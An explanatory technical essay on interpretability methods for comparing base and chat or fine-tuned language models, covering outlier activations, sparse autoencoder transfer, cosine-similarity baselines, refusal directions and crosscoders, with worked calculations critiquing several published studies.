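The number of BOS outliers barely changed between the base and chat versions. Per 100,000 tokens, Mistral-7B had about 118 in the base version and 116 in the chat version, and Qwen had 49 in both. But newline outliers in Mistral-7B roughly doubled, from 49 in the base version to 101 in the chat version, and paragraph symbols were no longer listed as outliers. In the chat version of Qwen, about 120 new outliers appeared near the start of the text.

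At these other tokens, an activation can be very long in only one of the two models. If the extra length lies in a direction the other model's activation lacks, cosine similarity falls and squared error rises. Some differences may be small, because a token just below the threshold in one model could be just above it in the other.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect in Mixtral, where chat training removed a massive activation at newlines. The count may also depend on how researchers divide their texts. According to *House of Cards*, Mistral-7B has a massive activation at the first delimiter, such as a full stop or newline, only if no BOS token comes before it. Some of the texts Kissane and colleagues used may therefore have begun partway through a document.

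When outliers fall on different tokens in the base and chat models, a filter based on activation norm removes different tokens from each. To compare paired activations, researchers would need to exclude a token from both models if it is an outlier in either.

### Further training, and the failure on Gemma

Training the base Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens of chat activations largely fixed the problem. With outliers included, its squared error fell from 724,350 to 1,189 and its explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%. In Qwen, training on 2.5 million tokens raised explained variance from −160.2% to 74.2%. Five million tokens contain roughly 11,000 outliers, and many of these are probably nearly identical, which may be why so little training was enough.

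The further training also helped with ordinary tokens. The Mistral SAE scored 65.4% afterward, higher than its earlier 60.9% with outliers excluded. Better reconstruction of the outliers, which make up 0.22% of tokens, could add only about a tenth of a point to the earlier score. Chat training had therefore changed ordinary activations too, in ways the base SAE could partly relearn.

Excluding outliers did not make SAEs transfer well between the third pair, Gemma v1 2B and its chat version. The base SAE recovered only 25% of the chat model's loss, and its squared error was 40,534, compared with 302 for the chat model's own SAE. In the other direction, the chat SAE raised the base model's loss from 2.11 to 98.30. All outliers in both models were BOS tokens, and they made up the same share of tokens in each, so a change in their location can't explain the failure. Kissane and colleagues attribute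 it to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights.

Base SAEs did transfer to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, so the problem does not affect every Gemma model. Even with that model, the researchers who trained SAEs on the chat version left out the fixed tokens that open the user's turn, because those tokens' activations have much larger norms than others.

### Whether a cosine of 0.96 means "almost identical"

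The follow-up post measured cosine similarity directly in two pairs of models. The similarity was 0.9648 at layer 8 for Mistral-7B and its mathematics version, and 0.6691 at layer 6 for Gemma v1 2B and a model that was both trained for chat and fine-tuned on Python code. A commenter wrote that in a very high-dimensional space, 0.96 means "almost identical".

The post's cosine of 0.96 needs to be compared with a baseline from real activations, which the post does not report. It is about 60 standard deviations above the average for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, whose cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. But activations are anisotropic, and *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that their average cosines are far above those of random vectors of the same dimension.

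Outlier tokens do not explain the high score. The researchers averaged the cosine at each token over all texts and positions, including the outliers, which made up 0.7% of the Mistral activations. Even if every outlier had a cosine of exactly 1, removing them would lower the average only from 0.9648 to 0.9646.

A component shared by all tokens could have a much larger effect. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured the average cosine between the last-token activations of different Wikipedia prompts. It was about 0.2 in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, and varied little between layers. Using this average as the floor, the correction from the shared-component example, (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor), gives 0.96 for a floor of 0.2 and 0.82 for a floor of 0.8.

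The commenter's reading is therefore fairly well supported for Mistral, though the same raw score would be weaker evidence for it in Pythia. The floor is approximate because it comes from a later version of Mistral and only from last tokens, but it would have to be about 0.93 for the adjusted similarity to fall to 0.5. An outlier dimension that varies between tokens could inflate the score without raising this floor, but Parupudi found that Mistral-7B's largest coordinate accounts for little of the variance.

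Even without any inflation, two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 can differ noticeably. If they have the same length and a cosine of 0.9648, the difference between them is 27% as long as either vector, and its squared length is 7% of theirs. The base SAE's explained variance fell from 68% on the base model to 58% on the mathematics version, roughly as expected if the SAE captured very little of the change. The SAE raised the prediction loss by nearly the same amount on both, 0.15 on the base model and 0.16 on the mathematics version.

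The post also compared how strongly individual SAE features activated in the two models across the same tokens. For 1,000 features in the Mistral pair, the average correlation was 0.958. As with CKA, a constant component doesn't affect correlation, but a few tokens can dominate it. The researchers did not exclude outliers from this test.

In the Gemma pair, the cosine similarity at the first token was again close to 1, even though the average feature correlation was 0.39 and the base SAE's explained variance was −1,027%.

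Neither of these pairs is a base model and its chat version, so the 0.96 doesn't directly measure the effect of chat training. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their chat versions in *Feature Drift*. They dispute that similar activations fully explain why SAEs transfer, because the cosine between base and chat activations was below 0.9 at 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer.

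## Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning: raw activations and sparse features

Researchers can also run an SAE on two versions of a model and compare which features are active. Chopra (2026) did this with Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. The average cosine similarity between the raw activations stayed at or above 0.960, while that between the SAE features fell as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the raw activations hides a significant change in what they represent.

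The experiment compares Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, with copies fine-tuned further on narrow tasks. Chopra calls the starting model the base model, but it is already a chat model, so the experiment doesn't measure the difference between a base model and its chat version.

### Four tasks, two scores

Chopra fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each of four tasks, updating all its parameters. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in GSM8K it solves school mathematics problems. WildJailbreak is used to train it to refuse harmful requests, and a tool-calling dataset is used to train it to call software functions in a fixed format. The first three tasks each had 2,000 training examples and 100 held-out texts, while tool calling had only 50 training examples and 13 held-out texts.

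The raw score compares activations at the same token before and after training, and averages the cosines within each text and then across texts. The SAE score does the same with the lists of feature activations. Chopra used SAEs that Google had trained on the starting model, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, and kept them fixed throughout. These are the scores at the end of training, using the widest SAE, with 262,144 features:

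| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, SAE | Layer 13, raw | Layer 13, SAE | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(Chopra's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22, without explaining the difference.)

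Raw cosine and SAE cosine are both lowest at layer 22 for every task, and both generally fall as training continues. But tool calling changed layer 22 slightly more than WildJailbreak did when measured by raw cosine, and much less when measured by SAE cosine.

### How far a cosine of 0.96 moves an activation

If two vectors x and y both have length L, the length of the difference between them is

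‖x − y‖ = L √(2(1 − cos))

A cosine of 0.96 therefore means a displacement of about 28% of the activation's length. Even if fine-tuning also changed the length, the displacement at that angle would be at least 28% of the original length. At layer 7, a cosine of 0.996 means a displacement of about 9%.

These figures are averages, and Chopra doesn't report the spread across tokens. A score of 0.96 could mean that every token has a cosine of 0.96, or that nine tenths of the tokens are unchanged and the rest have a cosine of 0.6.

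How large 28% is depends on how far apart the activations for different texts are. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, measured this in the same starting model with twenty short, unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." The average cosine similarity between their activations at layer 15 was 0.982, so the activations for two unrelated sentences were only about 19% of an activation's length apart. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI moved the activations at layer 13 by about 13%, or about two thirds of that distance.

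At layer 13, the correction used in the Mistral comparison, with a floor of 0.982, lowers the raw score from 0.992 to 0.56. That is below the SAE score of 0.830, so a shared component could explain the whole gap between the raw and SAE scores at this layer.

However, the true floor for Chopra's texts may be lower. Jeong's method uses the last token of each text, which for these sentences is probably a full stop, and full stops may be more alike than random tokens. Jeong also ran the models in float16, which made the base version of Gemma 3 1B numerically unstable beyond about layer 12. A floor of 0.982 at layer 22 is also unlikely because it would mean that the same text's activations before and after fine-tuning are less similar than those of two unrelated texts.

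For MultiNLI, a lower floor of about 0.95 at layer 13 and 0.91 at layer 22 would still make the corrected raw score equal the SAE score. Nobody has published the floor for these texts and layers.

### The main direction of the change

Chopra also looked for the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations. The analysis takes the difference between the activations after and before training at up to 2,000 tokens, subtracts the average difference, and finds the principal components of what remains. This is how much of the variance the first component explained:

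| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| GSM8K | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 89.3% | 20.3% |
| Tool calling | 74.8% | 17.7% |

Chopra takes this to mean that fine-tuning makes broad, simple changes in early layers and more varied ones in later layers.

The first token of each text could also produce the concentration at layer 7. Chopra doesn't mention excluding it, and Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B's massive activations are far larger when the text starts with a BOS token. One token barely affects an average of cosines, but it can have a large effect on variance, which depends on squared lengths. Suppose one sampled token in 100 is a BOS token and the activations of the other tokens change by 9% of their length in scattered directions. The BOS activations would all change in the same way, because they don't depend on the text that follows.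 To account for 79% of the variance, each would have to change by about 1.7 times the length of an ordinary activation. If the BOS activation were 50 times as long as an ordinary one, that would be only 3.5% of its length. A change in length alone would be enough, and it would leave the BOS token's cosine at exactly 1.

Subtracting the average difference also removes any shift that fine-tuning applied equally to every token, and such shifts may matter. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which narrow fine-tuning left a bias in the activations strong enough to identify the subject of the training data.

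To interpret the components, Chopra moved the original activations along each one and counted the SAE features that switched on or off. WildJailbreak was the only task for which more features switched at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10), and Chopra concludes that safety training mainly acts on earlier layers. But the method keeps the ten most affected features for each component it flags as unusual, so these totals only show that it flagged three components at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Both cosines show more change at layer 22 than at layer 7 for WildJailbreak, as they do for the other tasks.

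### Why SAE features can exaggerate a change

An SAE subtracts a constant vector from activations before comparing them with its feature directions. If that constant is close to the mean activation, the subtraction removes most of the component that all tokens share. McDougall and colleagues also penalized features that are active too often, and found that they could eliminate every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. Without such features, the SAE can represent what all tokens share only through its constants. Because the SAE cosine largely leaves out this shared component, it can differ widely from the raw cosine even if the SAE reveals nothing new.

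This step may contain an error. McDougall and colleagues built the subtraction into the other parameters of the released SAEs so that users don't have to do it. The formula in Chopra's paper subtracts the constant anyway. If the code follows the formula, it subtracts the constant a second time, and the SAE receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. This could have raised or lowered the SAE cosine.

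Thresholds are another reason. In these SAEs, a feature keeps its value if it is above a learned threshold and becomes zero otherwise. If the threshold is 1 and fine-tuning lowers a value from 1.02 to 0.98, the feature goes from 1.02 to 0. If 50 equally strong features are active at a token before fine-tuning and 50 after, the cosine is the share that the two sets have in common, so a score of 0.557 means that about 22 of the 50 were replaced.

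Some of those replacements may reflect only small changes in the activations. A wide SAE often splits one broad feature into several finer ones, whose directions can be similar. A small movement can switch the activation from one of these to another, and the SAE cosine counts the two as unrelated. Chopra found the same pattern with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, so extreme width can't be the only cause. Thresholds can also hide change, because a feature that stays below its threshold contributes nothing to the score, however much its value changes.

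Chen and colleagues found that SAE features can be very sensitive to tiny numerical differences. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, recorded which features at layer 14 tended to be active with which features at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. Analyzing the same model on a different type of GPU, which rounds numbers slightly differently, changed the links about as much as repeating the fine-tuning with a new random seed.

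Changing only the seed made a large difference. About 6% of the links differed between the starting model and a fine-tuned one, and 3.4% to 3.8% differed between two fine-tuned models that varied only in their seed. The effect of fine-tuning was still clearly larger than this noise, and Chen and colleagues found the same in Llama-3.1-8B. Chopra reports one run for each task, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in SAE cosine would appear in another run.

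### An outdated dictionary

The SAE may also describe the fine-tuned model inaccurately, because its features were fitted to the model before fine-tuning. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text generated by the previous round's model. They trained comparison copies for just as long on real text. The original SAE performed progressively worse on the models trained on generated text than on the comparison models. Training the SAE a little further on each new model largely closed the gap in reconstruction.

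Better reconstruction did not always restore the original features. In Pythia-160M, classifiers that used all of the updated SAE's features recovered, but those using only the few most useful features did not. Gupte and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear autoencoder, in which rotating the features within the space they span leaves the reconstruction unchanged but spreads information from one feature over many.

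An SAE can still fit a model after fine-tuning. In Qwen3-1.7B, Chen and colleagues' original SAE reconstructed the fine-tuned model's activations as accurately as the starting model's. But their fine-tuning was much lighter than Chopra's, training only a small set of added parameters for 29 steps. Chopra doesn't report the SAE's reconstruction error after fine-tuning, which would show whether it still fitted the model.

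Training a new SAE for the fine-tuned model would not be enough to show how fine-tuning changed the features, because further training changes an SAE's features even if the model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a collection of data and code for a paper under review, controls for this by retraining the SAE in the same way on activations from the unchanged model, so any drift in its features must come from the retraining.

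### Finding the change without an SAE

Other measures of raw activations can detect the kind of change that Chopra found with an SAE. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained Gemma 3 1B on conversations with an assistant, so their experiment is closer to a base and chat comparison than Chopra's. They centred each model's activations, found the directions with the most variance, and measured the average angle between the two sets of directions. This angle is zero if the two sets span the same subspace. It weights every chosen direction equally, so the largest one can't dominate as it does in a raw cosine.

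As training continued, the angle correlated almost perfectly with the distance between the two models' SAE features at four layers. This suggests that the change is visible in the raw activations when a few large components don't dominate the measure. The evidence is limited, because two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if they measure different things. Rofin and colleagues also tried CKA, but found it too noisy during fine-tuning to be useful.

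They found that higher learning rates moved the activations further from the starting model, even when the training loss was the same. Chopra used a single learning rate, so the scores may depend on that rate as well as on the task.

### Measurements that would separate the causes

Chopra did not remove outlier dimensions or the first token, and did not compare centred activations. The experiment therefore can't show why the two cosines differ. These measurements on the same models and texts would help:

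| Possible cause | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A component that all tokens share | Subtract the starting model's mean from both sets of activations and recompute the raw cosine | It falls to about the level of the SAE cosine |
| Outlier dimensions that vary between tokens | Standardize both sets with the starting model's statistics | The raw cosine falls well below its centred value |
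| Thresholds | Move the original activations in random directions, as far as fine-tuning moved them, and run the SAE again | The SAE cosine falls about as far as it did after fine-tuning |
| Switching between similar features | Compare the SAE's reconstructions, without the constant, instead of its features | The reconstructions have a much higher cosine than the features |
| An outdated dictionary | Compare the SAE's reconstruction error before and after fine-tuning | The error is much larger afterwards |

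The first measurement subtracts the starting model's mean from both models' activations, because subtracting each model's own mean would erase any constant shift that fine-tuning added.

The random-direction test is especially useful because it gives the SAE cosine a baseline. At layer 22 after MultiNLI training, the test would move each activation by about 28% of its length. If the SAE cosine then fell to about 0.56, the published score would reflect little beyond the size of the displacement. If the cosine stayed much higher, fine-tuning must have moved the activations in directions that affect the SAE's features more than random ones do.

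Repeating the comparison with a randomly generated dictionary would test whether the learned features matter. Chen and colleagues could still detect the effect of their fine-tuning with a random dictionary. If one with a similar constant and thresholds gave Chopra's activations equally low scores, the drop would not be evidence that fine-tuning had changed the particular concepts the SAE's features represent.

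## Refusal and other concepts: comparing only the relevant directions

An SAE describes a model with thousands of features, most of which are irrelevant to any particular question about chat training. A subspace-restricted comparison uses only the relevant directions. For example, to find out whether chat training changed how a model represents refusal, a researcher can choose the directions that track refusal and compare the base and chat models only along those.

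### Projecting onto the chosen directions

The columns of a matrix P are k directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If two directions overlapped, whatever they had in common would count twice. The researcher centres both models' activations, X and Y, and replaces them with XP and YP. Each token then has k numbers instead of d, and cosine similarity and CKA are calculated from these as before.

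Suppose the chosen directions hold 1% of an activation's squared length. Chat training reverses this part and leaves the other 99% unchanged. The total cosine is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, while the cosine within the chosen directions is −1. Other changes to the same part lower the total even less:

| What happens to the 1% | Total cosine | Cosine within the chosen directions |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 1 | 1 |
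| It disappears | 0.995 | Undefined |
| It turns by a right angle | 0.99 | 0 |
| It reverses | 0.98 | −1 |

One percent of the squared length is a large share for a single direction. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the average direction holds 1/4,096 of the squared length, and reversing the component along such a direction gives a total cosine of 0.9995.

CKA cannot detect a reversal that happens at every token, or a rotation, whether it is computed on the whole activations or only within the chosen directions. Cosine similarity can detect the reversal. With only one direction, though, the cosine at each token can only be 1 or −1, so correlating the two models' projections across tokens is better. CKA with one direction is the square of that correlation, so it loses the sign.

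The result also depends on which model supplied the directions. If chat training moved a concept to a new direction, projecting onto the base model's direction would make the concept seem to have disappeared from the chat model. Using the directions from both models together avoids this.

Outlier dimensions can still affect the projections. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation 100 times that of the others, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. A random direction has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length in that coordinate, so the outlier contributes 100²/4,096, or about 2.4, times as much variance to the projection as all the other coordinates combined. If the outlier has the same values in both models and the other coordinates are uncorrelated between them, the projections still have a correlation of 0.71. Standardizing the activations first or setting the outlier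 coordinate to zero in each chosen direction prevents this.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) gives an example of how a small part of a representation can matter in practice. The researchers edited the internal representations of image and text classifiers to remove a concept, then used CKA to compare the representations before and after. Some edits left CKA high but made the classifier much less accurate on the group of examples it handled worst. Another method often lowered CKA more but preserved more of that accuracy.

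### Comparing the directions themselves

Researchers can also compute a concept direction separately in each model and take the cosine between the two directions. For refusal, they usually compute the direction from a group of harmful requests and a group of harmless ones.

A component that is the same for every prompt appears in both groups' means, so subtracting one mean from the other removes it. A constant outlier dimension therefore can't inflate the cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the chat model's.

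A dimension that varies strongly between prompts can, because the two groups' means differ by chance. Suppose an outlier coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 and takes the same values in both models. With 128 prompts in each group, the typical chance difference between the means is 50 × √(2/128) = 6.25. Let the real difference between the groups have length 5, lie in other coordinates and point in unrelated directions in the two models. The cosine between the two concept directions is then

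6.25² / (6.25² + 5²) = 0.61

although the models represent the concept in completely different ways. The chance difference has the same sign in both models because they read the same prompts. Using half of the prompts for the base direction and the other half for the chat direction makes the errors independent, so they no longer push the cosine upwards, though they still make it noisy. Standardization reduces the noise too.

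If a concept needs several directions, each model has a subspace for it instead of a single vector, and principal angles compare the two subspaces. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of vectors, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that pair, and so on. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains how to calculate them. If the columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. The average cosine is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical or one contains the other.

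### What counts as a high or low cosine

Random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between unrelated directions is close to zero. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), a random direction had a cosine smaller than 0.05 in magnitude with both the refusal direction and a persona direction, in a Llama and a Qwen model. The refusal and persona directions had cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 with each other. These values would look negligible as similarities between whole activations, but they are much larger in magnitude than the cosines with a random direction.

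*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean principal angle of about 88.7 degrees between random subspaces of a space with roughly 4,000 dimensions. It also reports a chance-level CKA of up to about 0.2 between activations projected onto its chosen directions and onto random ones. CKA can show more similarity by chance than principal angles do because it compares the projected activations, and two perpendicular directions can both pick up the same high-variance dimension.

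Measured similarity also has a practical ceiling, because two estimates of the same direction in the same model don't match exactly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) recomputed a refusal direction from small random subsets of the prompts. The average cosine was 0.96 with the full-data direction, but only 0.70 with a direction from a separate dataset. If researchers compute the base direction from one dataset and the chat direction from another, a cosine of 0.70 may therefore reflect only the difference in prompts.

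### Refusal directions before and after chat training

Du and colleagues compared directions in Llama-3.1-8B, its chat version and an intermediate version trained only to imitate good replies. The truthfulness directions were very similar in all three. The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both trained versions, so most of the change happened in the imitation stage.

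The cosine may be low partly because of how Du and colleagues chose the refusal direction. They computed a candidate at every layer and token position and kept the most effective one. If the best candidates for the base and chat models came from different layers, their cosine would be lower than that of candidates from the same layer.

Prompt format also complicates the comparison. Chat models are trained with a template, a set of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, but base models usually are not. Researchers therefore often take the chat activation at the last template token and the base activation at an ordinary line break, so a difference between the two directions could come from the model, the format, or both. Running both models on the same text, once with the template and once without, would separate the two causes.

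In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) had more control over the training. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B on similar but not identical data in three ways: on good replies, on replies that also explain the safety decision, and on pairs of better and worse replies. They computed refusal directions from 256 pairs of prompts. In all three model families, the directions produced by the three methods differed from the base model's and from each other. Training on explanations gave the most distinct direction.

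Even the two more similar methods produced different directions. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between their directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 across the late layers. The direction depends on how the developers trained the chat version, so there is no single chat direction to compare a base model with.

### Earlier results from Llama 2

*Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an early, rough write-up of a day's experiment, found more similarity between the two models' concept directions. The experiment used multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each question, it ran each model on one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. The concept direction was the average difference between the activations at the two answers.

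In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between the base and chat directions was near 1 in the first layers and then fell. For some behaviours it rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Similarity generally fell with depth but peaked between layers 7 and 15. They concluded that chat training had less effect on how those layers represent information. Base-model directions also worked well as steering vectors in the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15.

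The high values in the first layers probably have little to do with the concepts, because activations there still depend mostly on the current token, which in this experiment was part of the answer. The peak is more informative, but neither source reports the cosine between directions for different behaviours. If the base direction for sycophancy also had a cosine of 0.8 with the chat direction for some unrelated behaviour, much of the 0.9 would come from the multiple-choice format.

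These results don't conflict with the low refusal cosine in Llama 3.1. The models and prompts differ, and chat training may change how a model responds to a harmful request far more than how it represents the answer to a multiple-choice question.

### Which features are active in six pairs of models

Galichin and colleagues made the broadest comparison of base and chat models, covering two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They recorded both models' activations on 10 million tokens of web text, excluding BOS and end-of-text tokens, and measured the share of tokens where the cosine between the two was below 0.9. The median share across the six pairs was 13.0% about a third of the way through the network, 17.1% just past the middle and 12.7% three quarters of the way through.

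Galichin and colleagues don't mention subtracting the mean, so a component common to all tokens may have raised these cosines. If that component produced a baseline cosine of 0.5, a raw cosine of 0.9 would correspond to a corrected one of 0.8, and more tokens would fall below 0.9 after subtracting the mean.

Galichin and colleagues then asked whether an SAE trained on the base model could still describe the chat activations at these tokens. They divided the SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations, and got values between 0.3 and 0.7. They take any value below 1 as evidence that the SAE captures something specific to the chat model.

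A ratio below 1 is weaker evidence than that. In the earlier example, the base activation is c + a and the chat activation is c + b, where a and b each have length s. If the SAE reproduced only the shared component c, its squared error would be s². The squared distance between the two activations is 2s² when a and b are unrelated, so the ratio would be 0.5 even though the SAE had captured nothing specific to the chat model. Ratios well below 0.5 are more convincing.

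Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models at the same token by the number active in either, and found an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation has about 100 active features, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Two random sets of 100 features from a dictionary of 65,536 would share almost none, but a fairer baseline would be the overlap between unrelated tokens of similar text, which Galichin and colleagues don't report.

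Some of the difference in features comes from selection, because overlap was measured only where the activations were already known to differ. As with the Gemma 3 feature cosines, moving the base activations in random directions would give a baseline.

The choice of text also affects the comparison. The base model's SAE left about 5 percentage points more variance unexplained on chat text than on web text. Switching to the chat model on the same chat text added only another 2 to 3 points. If a study runs each model on its own kind of text, much of the measured difference may come from the text.

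### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues looked more closely at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active each was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. They then combined the directions of the top-ranked features, using only positive weights, to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

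| Number of features | Cosine, features chosen from the base model | Cosine, features chosen from the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 features were in both sets. A further test showed that the features chosen from the chat model influence refusal.

A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, compared with 12% for a cosine of 0.34. Galichin and colleagues give no random baseline, but one can be estimated from the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations. Of 64 random directions, about half would point partly towards the refusal direction and could receive a positive weight. This gives a cosine of roughly √(32/2,304), or 0.12, which is much lower than the cosine for either set of features.

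The advantage of the features chosen from the chat model is partly built in. If feature j has direction wⱼ and strength zⱼ, the difference between the SAE's mean reconstructions of the two groups is

Σⱼ (mean of zⱼ on harmful requests − mean of zⱼ on harmless requests) wⱼ

Apart from the SAE's error, the chat model's refusal direction is a sum of terms, one for each SAE feature. Choosing the features with the largest differences in the chat model therefore selects the largest terms in that sum, which gives those features an advantage in rebuilding the direction. For a fair comparison, the researchers would also need to rebuild the base model's own direction from both sets of features. Choosing the features with one set of prompts and computing the target direction from another would remove the part of the advantage that comes from chance.

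### Reused features or new ones

Galichin and colleagues argue from these results that chat training mostly reuses old features by changing when and how strongly they activate. They call this feature drift, and use it to explain why base SAEs transfer to chat models. The small overlap of 5 features fits their view, since the chat model's refusal direction uses features that the base SAE already had but that activate less on harmful requests in the base model.

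An SAE trained on the base model can describe a chat model only in terms of the base model's features. If chat training created a new direction, the SAE would either approximate it with existing features or leave it in the reconstruction error. This method can therefore show how well the base model's features describe the chat model, but it can't discover new ones.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two models at once, so it can represent both features the models share and features specific to one of them. Each feature has one strength at each token but two directions, one for each model. A feature whose base direction has almost no length is a candidate for something only the chat model represents. If both directions have a similar length, their cosine shows whether the two models represent the feature in the same way. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma,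 Bricken and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version at Anthropic and found that the cosines of shared features peaked near 1 but extended to negative values. The features with negative cosines are active on the same text in both models but point in different directions, which a high average cosine could hide.

Crosscoders can also make a concept look chat-only when the base model has it too. Minder and colleagues identified two causes in the original training method, which penalizes each feature by its strength times the combined length of its base and chat directions. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that activate together, because the pair incurs the same penalty as a single shared feature.

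In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that this method classed as chat-only also existed in the base model. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that keeps a fixed average number of features active per token and has no penalty on length. Most of its chat-only features passed the same checks, including features for false information from the user and for several reasons to refuse.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often had no clear meaning. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more cases to be worth including. Reserving some features for what the models share made the exclusive ones easier to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reserves features for each model from the start. *Delta-Crosscoder*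 (2026) tested a version that reserves features for the differences between models. That version found a feature behind the trained behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models, while the next best crosscoder did so in six.

Even a genuine chat-only feature isn't proof that chat training created something new. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to activate on different text, because both models share a single activation strength for each feature. If an old concept is active at different tokens in the chat model, the crosscoder may need a separate feature for it. Some of their chat-only features could therefore be examples of the drift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

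When Du and colleagues copied activations that carry factual knowledge from the base model into the chat model, the chat model could nearly always use them. Copying from the chat model into the base model often failed. Chat training seems to have kept the old representations usable while adding some that the base model can't use.

Minder and colleagues also found that 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. The two models' predictions differed over three times as much in the first nine tokens of a reply as across the whole reply. Web text contains neither template tokens nor replies, so a comparison on it can give a high similarity score simply because it leaves out the places where the models differ most.

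### Large changes and important changes

A large change in activations is not necessarily the one that changes behaviour. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, from September 2026, compares the size of activation changes with their effect on behaviour in four models fine-tuned for sentiment classification, translation or question answering. For each task, the researchers estimated which 400 connections between the model's components mattered most. Disrupting these connections lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random ones.

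The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the layers where attention had changed most. The researchers conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance.

The study measures how much a component matters to the fine-tuned model, not how much the change in that component matters. A component that the base model already used for the task can be essential without changing. To find the changes that matter, researchers would need to undo them one layer at a time and see which reversals restore the old behaviour. The four models also learned narrow tasks, so the result may not carry over to chat training.

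*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) concludes from overall similarity that fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's representations. The paper compares language models specialized for medicine with the models they came from, and finds that their weights have a high cosine similarity and that mostly the same neurons are active. But a high cosine similarity between weights shows only that the change is small compared with the weights, and the change could still be spread over many directions.

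Their results also show that a small change in the weights can matter a lot. Removing the weight shifts introduced by fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on medical questions from 72.4% to 25.3% in a Llama 3 model, but only from 79.3% to 78.9% in a Phi-3.5 model. Both models had weights very similar to those of their starting models, so the cosine similarity did not reveal this difference.

### Controls for the choice of directions

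If researchers choose directions because the two models differ along them, they will measure a difference even when chat training changed nothing. Suppose they run two identical models on different samples of text. The means of the 4,096 coordinates will differ slightly by chance. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1, their average magnitude is 0.8, but the ten largest average about 3.3. On new text, the differences in those same ten coordinates would average 0.8 again. Researchers therefore need to choose the directions on one set of prompts and compare the models on another.

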